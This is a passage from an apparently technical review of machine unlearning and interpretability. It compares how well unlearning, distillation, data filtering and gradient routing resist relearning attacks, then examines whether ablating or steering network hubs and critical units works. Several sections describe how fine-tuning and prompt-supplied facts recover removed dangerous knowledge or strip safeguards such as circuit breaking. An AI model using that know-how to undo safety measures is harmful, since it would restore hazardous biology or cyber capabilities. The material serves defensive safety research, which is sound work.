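The studies also measured different things. Lee, Hwang and colleagues measured how well the models forgot and retained knowledge, not how quickly they relearned it. When the researchers changed only the wrong vectors, the vectors that had learned the 400 answers stayed the same. The model must have stopped answering because the new changes canceled or bypassed the old ones, and further training might undo that. A model can therefore stop giving an answer even though the weights that store it haven't changed, so a good forgetting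 score is weak evidence that the knowledge was erased.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) found a similar result in models that learned their facts in ordinary training. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors that encode a concept. Directly ablating those vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

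In a more recent study, *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted knowledge in models and tested whether it returned after unlearning. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of six groups of invented people, and let each group's details change only its own 5% of the eligible weights. They then used several methods to make the models unlearn three of the groups. One method, OracleGrad, could change only the weights that held the details to be forgotten.

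The table shows the results for email addresses in the 7-billion-parameter model. The location score is the probability that a weight from the right place ranks above one from elsewhere when weights are ranked by how the method changed them. A score of 0.5 means the method did no better than chance.

| Unlearning method | Forgotten tokens still correct | Location score | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
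| AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 0.500 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 1.6% | 0.500 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 9.8% | 0.512 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 0.911 | −1.5 |

MemFlex and OracleGrad appear to differ only in their location scores. To test which forgotten details would return, the researchers fine-tuned each model on other people's details, then prompted it 200 times for each forgotten person's details. The models output many of the email addresses after MemFlex and AlphaEdit, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad.

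This supports the idea that location affects durability, but OracleGrad's advantage isn't consistent. SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad on phone numbers and driver's license numbers, and in the larger model MemFlex leaked no phone numbers. The attack was also mild, because the fine-tuning procedure changes only the last two layers, where the researchers had planted nothing. OracleGrad also differs from SimNPO in its training objective, not only in which weights it changes. A fairer comparison would apply OracleGrad's objective to an equal number of weights that don't hold the planted information.

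The studies suggest that where a developer intervenes has little effect on whether a model stops answering, but can affect whether the answer returns. This is of limited use for an ordinary model, because its developer doesn't know where the knowledge is. The published methods in the table changed the right weights no more than chance would predict. Shankar and colleagues add in their survey that localized editing assumes a developer can cleanly isolate the target knowledge, which is only approximately true in large models.

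### Directions that training restores slowly

A developer can also choose which directions in activation space to change. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the texts to be forgotten. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. The researchers argue that these directions reflect what the texts share, such as topic and grammar, while the many minor directions reflect what is specific to each text.

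Unlearning by gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant directions. Relearning then often reversed more than 90% of the change along them, but much less along the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues explain this with an approximate formula for the share of a change that relearning reverses:

share reversed = 1 − exp(−c × variance × steps),

where "variance" is how much the activations vary along the direction and c is a constant. Suppose c × variance is 1 for a dominant direction and 0.01 for a minor one. After five steps, relearning has reversed 99% of the change along the dominant direction and 5% along the minor one. After 300 steps, it has reversed 95% along the minor direction too, so by this formula the minor directions only delay relearning.

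The researchers also argue that the delay could last because, along minor directions, different texts need different corrections, which largely cancel when a training step averages over many texts. Training on related material would then never restore what was specific to the forgotten texts. Both arguments treat the network as roughly linear near its original weights, an approximation that becomes less accurate as training continues.

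Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), changes what an existing unlearning method tries to alter:

1. Run the original model on the texts to be forgotten and record its activations.
2. Find the average activation and the top few dominant directions.
3. Subtract the parts of each activation that lie along these directions.
4. Compute the unlearning objective on what is left, so that the pressure to change falls mainly on minor directions.

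They added MCU to two methods. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes activations on the forgotten texts towards a random vector. MLP Breaking pushes each MLP layer's output towards being perpendicular to the original output. Some versions also used CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang that removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

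The tests used questions about the dates of historical events and multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which stand in for dangerous knowledge in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The researchers applied unlearning to all the material, retrained on 80% of it and tested on the other 20%, which they had chosen to overlap as little as possible with the rest. When Deeb and Roger introduced this test in 2024, they recovered more than 88% of the knowledge that leading methods had seemed to remove.

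Many of the comparisons are unfair because the versions with and without MCU often forgot different amounts to begin with. In four pairs, though, the two versions' accuracy after unlearning differed by no more than one percentage point.

| Questions and base method | Before unlearning | After unlearning: without MCU | After unlearning: with MCU | After relearning: without MCU | After relearning: with MCU |
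|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 28.8% | 54.6% | 53.9% |
| Biology, MLP Breaking | 64.0% | 29.9% | 29.1% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Biology, MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.0% | 22.1% | 22.8% | 29.7% | 26.4% |
| Dates, RMU with CIR | 68.4% | 30.7% | 31.7% | 37.4% | 33.7% |

When models had forgotten equally with and without MCU, MCU lowered accuracy after relearning by 0.7 to 3.7 points. The paper's larger gains are partly due to weaker forgetting. For example, adding MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR cut the rise in accuracy on cybersecurity questions during relearning from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of that improvement came from accuracy being higher before relearning, at 25.9% instead of 20.2%.

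The gains also depend on the setup. On the biology questions, accuracy after relearning was 36.7% when the researchers removed two directions and 24.3% when they removed four. That difference is much larger than the gains in the table, so some of those gains may be due to chance.

CIR makes a much bigger difference. On biology, adding it to MLP Breaking lowered accuracy after relearning from 58.8% to 29.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It also preserved more general knowledge. MMLU fell from 65.1 in the original model to 58.7 with MLP Breaking alone, but only to 64.8 when CIR was added. Since CIR also steers unlearning away from dominant directions, its results support that approach better than MCU's own small gains do. These are strong results for edits to a finished model, though an attacker could train for longer or use different material.

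### Moving the wanted abilities into new weights

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. Rupa and Andy's student kept internal traces of its secrets even after imitating a clean teacher, but it had started from its old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested students that started from random weights.

Researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They used the English-only model as the teacher for two students, the bilingual model and a freshly initialized one. Both students learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and recorded the best result at each point. The formerly bilingual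 student relearned Korean quickly, while the fresh student was about as slow as the teacher, which had never learned it. They found the same pattern with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

A developer usually has no clean teacher, since making one means retraining without the unwanted data. But an ordinary unlearned model can serve instead:

1. The developer unlearns Korean by any standard method. The model's outputs no longer show the ability, though its weights still hold much of it.
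2. A new model starts with random weights, which hold neither language.
3. The new model learns to match the unlearned model's outputs. Those outputs express English but very little Korean, so training has almost nothing from which to build Korean.
4. The developer releases the new model and keeps the old one private.

This worked with all three unlearning methods tested, and in some cases relearning was nearly as slow as in a model trained only on filtered data. But the result depends on the teacher. In the arithmetic test, the teacher made with RMU kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right. A better teacher scored 80% and 1.3%, and its student was more resistant to relearning.

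Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights without replacing them completely. They call this method UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs). The student starts from

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × noise,

where α sets how much of the old model to destroy and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each old weight shrinks to 40% of its size and the noise is 6% of its usual strength at initialization. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher α made relearning slower but the repair longer, while β mattered much less. At its strongest, UNDO matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

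UNDO worked less well on Gemma-2-2B and the WMDP questions. It improved resistance to seven kinds of relearning attack, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. The researchers blame too little training, because their budget limited distillation to 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on. They also used a mild setting that shrank every weight by a quarter and added no noise. This leaves the old weights in the same proportions, so much of the old structure may have survived. These experiments don't show that the near-complete removal seen in small models carries over to a large one.

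### Filtering the training data

A developer can also leave a fact out of all the training text, so that no update stores it and an attacker has to teach it to the model for the first time. The model may also lack the supporting knowledge, as in the two-route example, where this lack slowed the model that never learned the answer.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first checks every document for terms from a list that another language model compiled from dual-use biology papers and similar texts. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training set, are kept without further checks. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those that seem to contain the unwanted knowledge.

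The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. Without it, the filter is stricter because it removes every document with two or more listed terms. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of documents from the main training set and 9.36% from the higher-quality text used in the final stage of training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what existing safeguards applied after training withstood, and that attackers can usually undo those safeguards within a few hundred steps. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, so an attacker with enough suitable text and computing power could probably fine-tune them further.

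Filtering doesn't stop a model from using knowledge supplied in the prompt, because it removes facts but leaves the ability to read and reason about them. When the filtered models received the missing information in the prompt, as they might from a search tool, they could use it to answer.

To close this gap, the researchers added circuit breaking, which trains the model to scramble its activations on harmful text and preserve them on harmless text. The two defenses complemented each other, but no defense the researchers tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt. An attacker can use fine-tuning to remove the circuit breaking and the prompt to supply the facts.

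The other drawback is that filtering has to happen before training. It adds little cost for a developer who is about to train a model anyway, but applying it to a finished model means paying for training again. The test models were also modest, trained only until the unfiltered version reached 50% on the public biology questions from WMDP. A more capable model might learn more from the few documents that a filter misses, or infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

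### Confining knowledge to weights set aside for it

Filtering throws the unwanted text away. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets the model train on it but controls where the knowledge goes. Selective gradient masking, a later version by Shilov and colleagues, is designed for removing capabilities. Boglioni and colleagues used the same basic technique to plant their personal details, and the procedure shows how it works:

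1. Before training, the developer sets aside some weights for the unwanted knowledge and labels the texts that contain it.
2. The model processes every text with all its weights, and training computes an update for each weight as usual.
3. If the text carries the label, the developer sets the updates to zero everywhere except in the reserved weights.
4. After training, the developer deletes or resets the reserved weights.

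Once the reserved weights are removed, the model has less left that would help it relearn the knowledge, because the labeled texts never changed its other weights. The developer also doesn't have to search for the knowledge after training, since they chose its location in advance. They could keep a complete copy of the model for trusted users, such as vetted biologists, and release a copy without the reserved weights.

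The barrier depends on good labels, because an unlabeled dangerous text updates the whole model. The remaining weights also learn general skills from the harmless text, and an attacker can build on those skills.

The reserved part has to be large enough for the model to learn the details. Boglioni and colleagues' models didn't learn them well enough for the experiment when each group had 1% or 2% of the eligible weights. At 5% they did, though they still learned less than unrestricted models. Reserving scattered single weights gave similar results to reserving whole heads and neurons. With or without the restriction, scores on four general benchmarks stayed close to those of the original model, except for a 4% difference on one benchmark in the larger model.

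The method adds little to the memory needed for training, because the researchers packed the masks for up to 32 groups into one 32-bit number per weight. Labeling the text is likely to be a greater burden. The researchers didn't test deleting the reserved weights. OracleGrad retrained them to forget, so its results are only indirect evidence of how well a model would resist relearning after deletion.

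### Comparing the options

| Where the developer acts | Route back that this closes | Durability measured | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers (Guo and colleagues) | Other components reading the fact from the residual stream | About 20% of forgotten sports recovered, against up to 63% for edits guided by the output | Finding the layers, then ordinary fine-tuning |
| Minor directions, with CIR (Xiao and colleagues) | Fast reversal along directions that many texts share | 26.4% on biology questions after relearning, against 29.7% with CIR alone | Fine-tuning; MMLU score down from 65.1 to 64.5 |
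| New weights, through distillation (Lee, Foote and colleagues) | Hidden structure in the old weights | Close to filtered retraining after 500 steps, in small models | 60–80% of retraining; MMLU down 4.88% in the larger test |
| Training data (O'Brien and colleagues) | Anything the model would have learned from the removed text | 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens | Under 1% extra computation, but only for a new model |
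| Weights reserved during training (Boglioni and colleagues) | Spread of the knowledge through the rest of the model | Fewest email addresses returned; no advantage over SimNPO on numerical details | Labels for the training text; weaker learning of the confined details |

The durability figures come from different attacks on different models, so they don't give a strict ranking. Filtering has withstood by far the longest attack, which makes sense because the model never trains on the unwanted text. Distillation is nearly as durable in small experiments, for a similar reason. Edits to finished models, by contrast, leave most of the old weights in place.

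CIR narrows the gap between edits and retraining. Until recently, relearning easily reversed almost every edit to a finished model, but at least one combination keeps accuracy on biology questions near guessing after retraining on most of the forgotten material. To find out whether such edits can replace filtering, researchers would have to test them with the same 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues used.

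The evidence favors filtering the training data when building a new model. The most promising plan for a model that is already trained is to unlearn with CIR and then distill the result into fresh weights, although none of these studies tested that combination. Many companies already distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and Lee, Foote and colleagues point out that adding an unlearning step first would cost these companies little.

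## Targeting hubs: the most connected or most influential units

Filtering and distillation rebuild a whole model. A developer who can change only a few parts of a finished model needs a way to choose them. A simple rule from network science is to target the hubs.

### Why hubs look like good targets

The idea of targeting hubs goes back to *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000), which simulated the loss of nodes from two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, links joined nodes at random, so most nodes had close to the average of four links. The second grew one node at a time, and each new node tended to link to nodes that already had many links. This produces a scale-free network, in which most nodes have only a few links and a small number have a great many.

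Removing a random 5% of the nodes from the scale-free network left the average shortest path between nodes unchanged, because most nodes have few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. The network fell apart into small fragments once the best-connected 18% or so were removed, whereas under random removal it only shrank as single nodes dropped off. The network with random links broke up after losing about 28% of its nodes, and it made little difference how the researchers chose them.

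Real networks were even more fragile. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled the average path length between nodes, and removing about 3% broke the network apart. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke apart when the most connected 6.7% were removed. If language models worked the same way, a researcher could ablate a few hubs and the rest of the model would be unable to bypass them.

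However, Albert and colleagues measured only whether paths remained, not what the network could still do. *Network Robustness Revisited* (2022) notes that experts know of several caveats to the result, but that these get much less attention than the result itself.

### Controlling a network takes different nodes

Most interventions on a language model aim to change what it does without breaking it. *Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) worked out which nodes, called driver nodes, someone must control with outside signals to move a network from any state to any other. It assumed that each node's state changes at a rate equal to a weighted sum of the node's inputs.

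A hub can be a poor driver because it may not be able to separately control the nodes it feeds, called leaves. Suppose a hub pushes one leaf with a strength of 1 and another with a strength of 2, and everything starts at zero. The second leaf will always have twice the value of the first, whatever signal the hub receives, so driving the hub can move both leaves but can never bring both to 1.

To find the driver nodes in any network, the researchers select as many links as possible so that no two start at the same node or end at the same node. Every node that no selected link points to needs its own signal. For a hub with three leaves, they can select only one link, because all three links start at the hub. Three of the four nodes therefore need their own signal: the hub, which has no incoming links, and any two leaves.

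In simulated networks, driver nodes (those that must receive a signal) were clearly less common among the third of nodes with the most links than among the third with the fewest. In real networks, driver nodes had fewer links than the average node or about the same number. Gene regulation networks needed signals at about 80% of their nodes, but a network of trust between Slashdot users needed them at only 4.5%. The feedback-vertex-set theorem, which doesn't assume linear rules, requires signals at 99.8% of the nodes in such a Slashdot network.

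The finding about hubs has limits. According to a summary on the Barabási laboratory's page *controlling networks*, a node is less likely to be a driver if it has many incoming links, but its outgoing links make no difference. The result also depends on how nodes behave by themselves. Liu and Barabási show that if one of a hub's two leaves also responds to its own value, for example by decaying, driving the hub alone is enough to control both. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) adds that the results apply only to linear dynamics on nodes, and that a model with activity on the links gives significantly different answers. Full control is also more than a safety team needs, since the team usually wants to change one behavior.

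Braunstein and colleagues showed in 2016 that, for many random networks, finding the fewest nodes whose removal breaks up the network is nearly the same problem as finding the fewest whose removal leaves no loops. This doesn't hold for networks with very large hubs. They also found that the best nodes to remove are effective as a group, so picking the nodes that do the most damage individually can be a poor choice.

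Links in these networks have no direction, so a loop doesn't imply feedback. If we ignore the direction of the links in a forward pass, the simplest loop is two parallel routes from the same input to the same output, such as those through a name mover head and its backup.

Research on mental illness gives another reason for caution. Psychologists draw networks of symptoms that tend to occur together, and some have suggested treating the most central symptom first. Suppose insomnia, worry and pain each cause fatigue. Fatigue has the most links, but treating it does nothing for the other three. In 2019, Dablander and Hinne simulated systems with known causes and found that a node's centrality was a poor guide to how much it affected the others.

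### A few units that every task needs

We learn little about a transformer by counting connections. Every component can affect every component in later layers through the residual stream, so all the heads in one layer have the same number of possible connections. Components in early layers have more only because more layers follow them. Removing heads and MLP layers also can't cut the network in two, because the residual stream bypasses them. A hub in a language model therefore has to be a unit with unusually large measured influence.

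Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for such units in 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to a 30-token passage 100 times and ranked units by how much their activity changed. They then zeroed the units one by one in that order, keeping the earlier ones at zero, until the model's perplexity rose at least tenfold.

Intervening on just three units in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.2 to about 22,400 and reduced its score to zero on all seven benchmarks, which included math, coding and factual questions. The abstract reports a rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude for a 72-billion-parameter model, but the results table gives that figure for Gemma-7B. A model that assigned every token equal probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, about 256,000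 for Gemma. Perplexity far above that means the model assigns high probability to wrong tokens, so the extra orders of magnitude don't represent more lost ability.

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was less fragile. Its perplexity passed the threshold only after 45 units were removed, and even then rose only from 7.4 to 101.

Most of the critical units are in the first or last layers, in the step where an MLP layer combines its neurons' activity into a vector for the residual stream. Each unit there appears to be one entry of that vector, not a neuron in the sense used so far. Yu and colleagues had already found "super weights" in the same step, which are single numbers, among the billions in a model, whose removal can severely damage it.

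The critical units do almost all of their damage as a group. In two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues zeroed every possible combination of the four critical units. These are the results for the smaller one:

| Units zeroed in Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 |
| All four | about 1,590,000 |

Any one of the four can keep the model working almost normally. A researcher who ablated units one at a time would see a rise of at most 3% and might conclude that none of them mattered. Ranking units by activity or by gradient also failed to find the critical ones in three models of about 70 billion parameters. Zeroing the top 1,000 units in either ranking raised perplexity only modestly.

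Removing the complete group of critical units has an effect that later layers can't repair, as the attack on the Internet would suggest. But it removes all of the model's abilities, not just dangerous ones such as explaining how to make a nerve agent. With two of its three critical units zeroed, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still ranked "Paris" first as the capital of France, with a probability of 0.46. With all three zeroed, the probability fell to 0.000005.

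### Hub features

Features found with a sparse autoencoder might make more selective targets. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used a model's weights to estimate how much attention each feature would attract from every other feature in the next layer. They call a feature a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. By this standard, 6.2% of features in Gemma-2-9B are hubs, compared with 0.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. Lowering the cutoff to 5% raises Gemma's share to 27%.

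The researchers then tested up to 100 hubs in each of 17 layers across the two models. They zeroed each hub on a text that strongly activated it, and compared the effect with that of zeroing an ordinary feature that was active at the same token and wrote a vector of about the same length. Zeroing the hub typically changed later tokens' attention to that token 9 to 37 times as much as zeroing the ordinary feature did, depending on the layer.

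The effect was tiny in absolute terms, with a median change of about 0.001 in most layers, on a scale where 1 is all of a token's attention. This is partly because the measure averages over all later tokens, typically 50 to 80 of them. An average of 0.001 could come from a change of 0.05 to 0.08 at a single token and none at the others. Liu and Deng measured only attention in one head of the next layer, so their test doesn't show whether removing a hub changes the model's answers, or whether later layers compensate for the removal.

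Features that promote a particular word had clearer effects on the output. Zeroing one of them typically changed the logit of its word by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with at most 0.13 for a matched feature. In Gemma and in the later layers of Llama, these features tended to be less involved in attention than others. A researcher who picks features by their role in attention could therefore miss the ones that affect the output most directly and selectively.

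The most complete map of hub features comes from Geneformer, a transformer that takes a cell's genes as input tokens. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated each of 4,065 features in one layer and recorded which features in three later layers changed strongly and consistently across 20 cells. Each change counts as an edge between two features. The map has 1,393,850 edges, an average of 343 per ablated feature. Only 72 of the ablated features have more than 1,000 edges, and the most connected has 2,138.

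Kendiukhov compares this pattern to a scale-free network and suggests that the model could be fragile if someone removed its hubs, but didn't test this. There is some reason to doubt it, because the largest hub has only about six times the average number of edges, and the 72 hubs together account for roughly 6–7% of all edges. In a scale-free network like the one Albert and colleagues simulated, the largest hub would typically have dozens of times the average.

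The number of edges a feature has also depends on its layer. A companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), found that one feature in Geneformer's first layer affected 8,028 later features. On average, the features tested in that layer affected 2,459 later features, compared with 615 for those tested near the end of the model. But the early features had 17 layers after them and the late ones only two, so the late features affected about twice as many features per later layer.

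Some features in the second-to-last layer responded to as many as 93 of the 120 features that Kendiukhov ablated. Like fatigue in the symptom network, they have many incoming links but can influence very little, since only one layer follows them.

Many of the edges also overlap. When Kendiukhov ablated related features in Geneformer together, the combined effect was 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects for pairs and 0.59 times for groups of three. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but with the kind of redundancy that hides backup heads, the joint damage is larger than the sum. One would expect a smaller joint effect if several features were all needed for the same later step and losing any one of them already disrupted it. Adding up the edges of several hubs would therefore overstate the effect of removing them all.

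### When pushing one neuron works

Steering a model too strongly makes its text incoherent, sometimes before the intended behavior changes. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) studies this problem for single neurons. Leverage is how far a neuron can move the model's internal state, and reach is the coherent change in behavior that follows.

In two of Liu's examples, a single neuron switched a harmless behavior. Adding the output vector of one neuron in Qwen3-4B made the model answer in Chinese instead of English on all 12 test prompts. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B made the model multiply two numbers when the prompt asked it to add them.

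Liu adds a larger or smaller amount of a neuron's output vector to the residual stream and measures the dose as

g = length of the added vector / length of the residual stream vector.

Later components normalize the residual stream before reading it, so only its direction matters to them. The neuron's vector is usually almost perpendicular to the residual stream, so the two form the short sides of a right triangle, and their sum is the long side. If θ is the angle between the sum and the neuron's vector, then

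cos θ = g / √(1 + g²).

With no dose, cos θ is 0. When the two vectors have the same length, g is 1 and cos θ is 0.71. As the dose grows, cos θ approaches 1 and the neuron's vector becomes much larger than everything else the model had computed.

Steering changes the behavior once cos θ reaches one threshold, the trigger, and the text collapses into repetition or gibberish once cos θ reaches another, the ceiling. According to Liu's control-window law, a neuron can control a behavior while keeping the text coherent only if the trigger is below the ceiling.

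Both the language switch and the arithmetic switch have a trigger of about 0.30, which takes a dose of

g = 0.30 / √(1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.31.

Most of the models Liu tested collapse at a dose of about 1.5, where cos θ is 1.5/√3.25, or 0.83. Behavior changes when cos θ reaches 0.30, so a wide range of doses can change these models' behavior without making them collapse. Gemma-3-4B collapses at a dose of only 0.31, where cos θ is 0.296, so it collapses just before its behavior would change.

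Liu attributes Gemma's fragility to a single dimension that accounts for almost all of the residual stream's length. An intervention that is small relative to the total length can therefore overwhelm the many other dimensions, where most of the computation happens.

A gap of 0.004 between the trigger and the ceiling would be too small to rely on. Control through a single neuron also fails in Gemma because the model normalizes each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. This prevents a neuron from raising cos θ above 0.19 through its own activity, however strongly a researcher activates it.

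The law is a problem for anyone who targets influential neurons, because a neuron with a longer output vector turns the residual stream faster for a given increase in activity and so makes the model collapse sooner. Gradient scores tend to favor such neurons. They also miss neurons whose output has almost no immediate effect on the next token but which later layers amplify once the push is large enough. Among 61 neurons that Liu compared, the gradient ranked the arithmetic switch last. It ranked the language switch in the bottom few percent.

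In another model, Liu already knew of four neurons that controlled a behavior. None of them was among the top 20 ranked by gradient, and 15 of those 20 had no useful effect. A search that compared neurons' activity on contrasting prompts, then filtered out those likely to cause collapse, found all four. Liu limits this finding to the simplest gradient score, which estimates how a small change affects the next token, and didn't test more elaborate versions.

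Liu also tested whether the law could predict the result of steering on 15 neurons not used to develop it. It correctly predicted whether a neuron had a usable window for 11 of the 15. Because 10 of the neurons had one, predicting a window every time would have been almost as accurate, so the test is little evidence that the law can predict which neurons will work.

The predicted ceilings were more useful. They were off by 0.14 on average, and by about 0.07 for neurons in the first 80% of the layers. After calibrating for the model family, Liu can estimate a ceiling from the weights and one forward pass on ordinary text, but still has to estimate the trigger from experience with similar behaviors. Liu acknowledges that without independent predictions of both thresholds, the law would be little more than a definition of coherent control.

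### What this means for ablation, steering and unlearning

Ablating hubs works best when the aim is to disable the whole model. The rest of the forward pass doesn't reverse the effect of removing the complete set of critical units, but the damage is too broad to study or suppress a single behavior. Targeting the components with the most influence on a single behavior can fail, as it did with the name mover heads.

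None of these studies directly tests whether removing hubs makes a selective ablation last. A fair test would remove hub features in one run and the same number of ordinary features in another, with the sets chosen to have the same direct effect on the behavior. It would then measure how much of that effect later layers undid, and how much each ablation changed predictions on unrelated text. The second measurement matters because damage to the layers that would otherwise have compensated could by itself make a hub ablation seem to last.

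Most of the evidence is against targeting hubs for steering. Liu's results suggest choosing neurons whose activity differs between prompts that call for the behavior and prompts that don't, then checking that the behavior changes well before the text collapses. Some highly connected neurons might still be useful. Qin and colleagues cite research on "super-neurons", which respond to unusually many unrelated things. Amplifying them can steer a model strongly, but switching them off has only a modest effect.

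Neither line of work shows that steering through a hub lasts through a long answer. Liu found that the language switch needed a smaller push when the model wrote more tokens before scoring, probably because the Chinese it had already written reinforced the steering. That would happen with any neuron that started the switch, whether or not it was a hub.

The most influential units are poor targets for unlearning because every subject depends on them. Qin and colleagues found the same critical units in models before and after fine-tuning, and with texts in five languages. Deleting them would remove dangerous knowledge along with everything else. The researchers didn't retrain any model after deleting its critical units, so we don't know how quickly the lost abilities would return. DistilBERT's recovery after losing half its neurons suggests that even severe damage may not last.

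Choosing the units most associated with a subject isn't reliable either, since removing DistilGPT2's place-name neurons did less damage than removing random ones. A better target would be a hub for one subject only, which supplies that knowledge to many later components but matters little to anything else. The fact-lookup layers that Guo and colleagues edited come closest, although they also look up other facts. Edits to these layers resisted relearning better on one task, but Guo and colleagues didn't test whether the number of components reading from the layers explained this.
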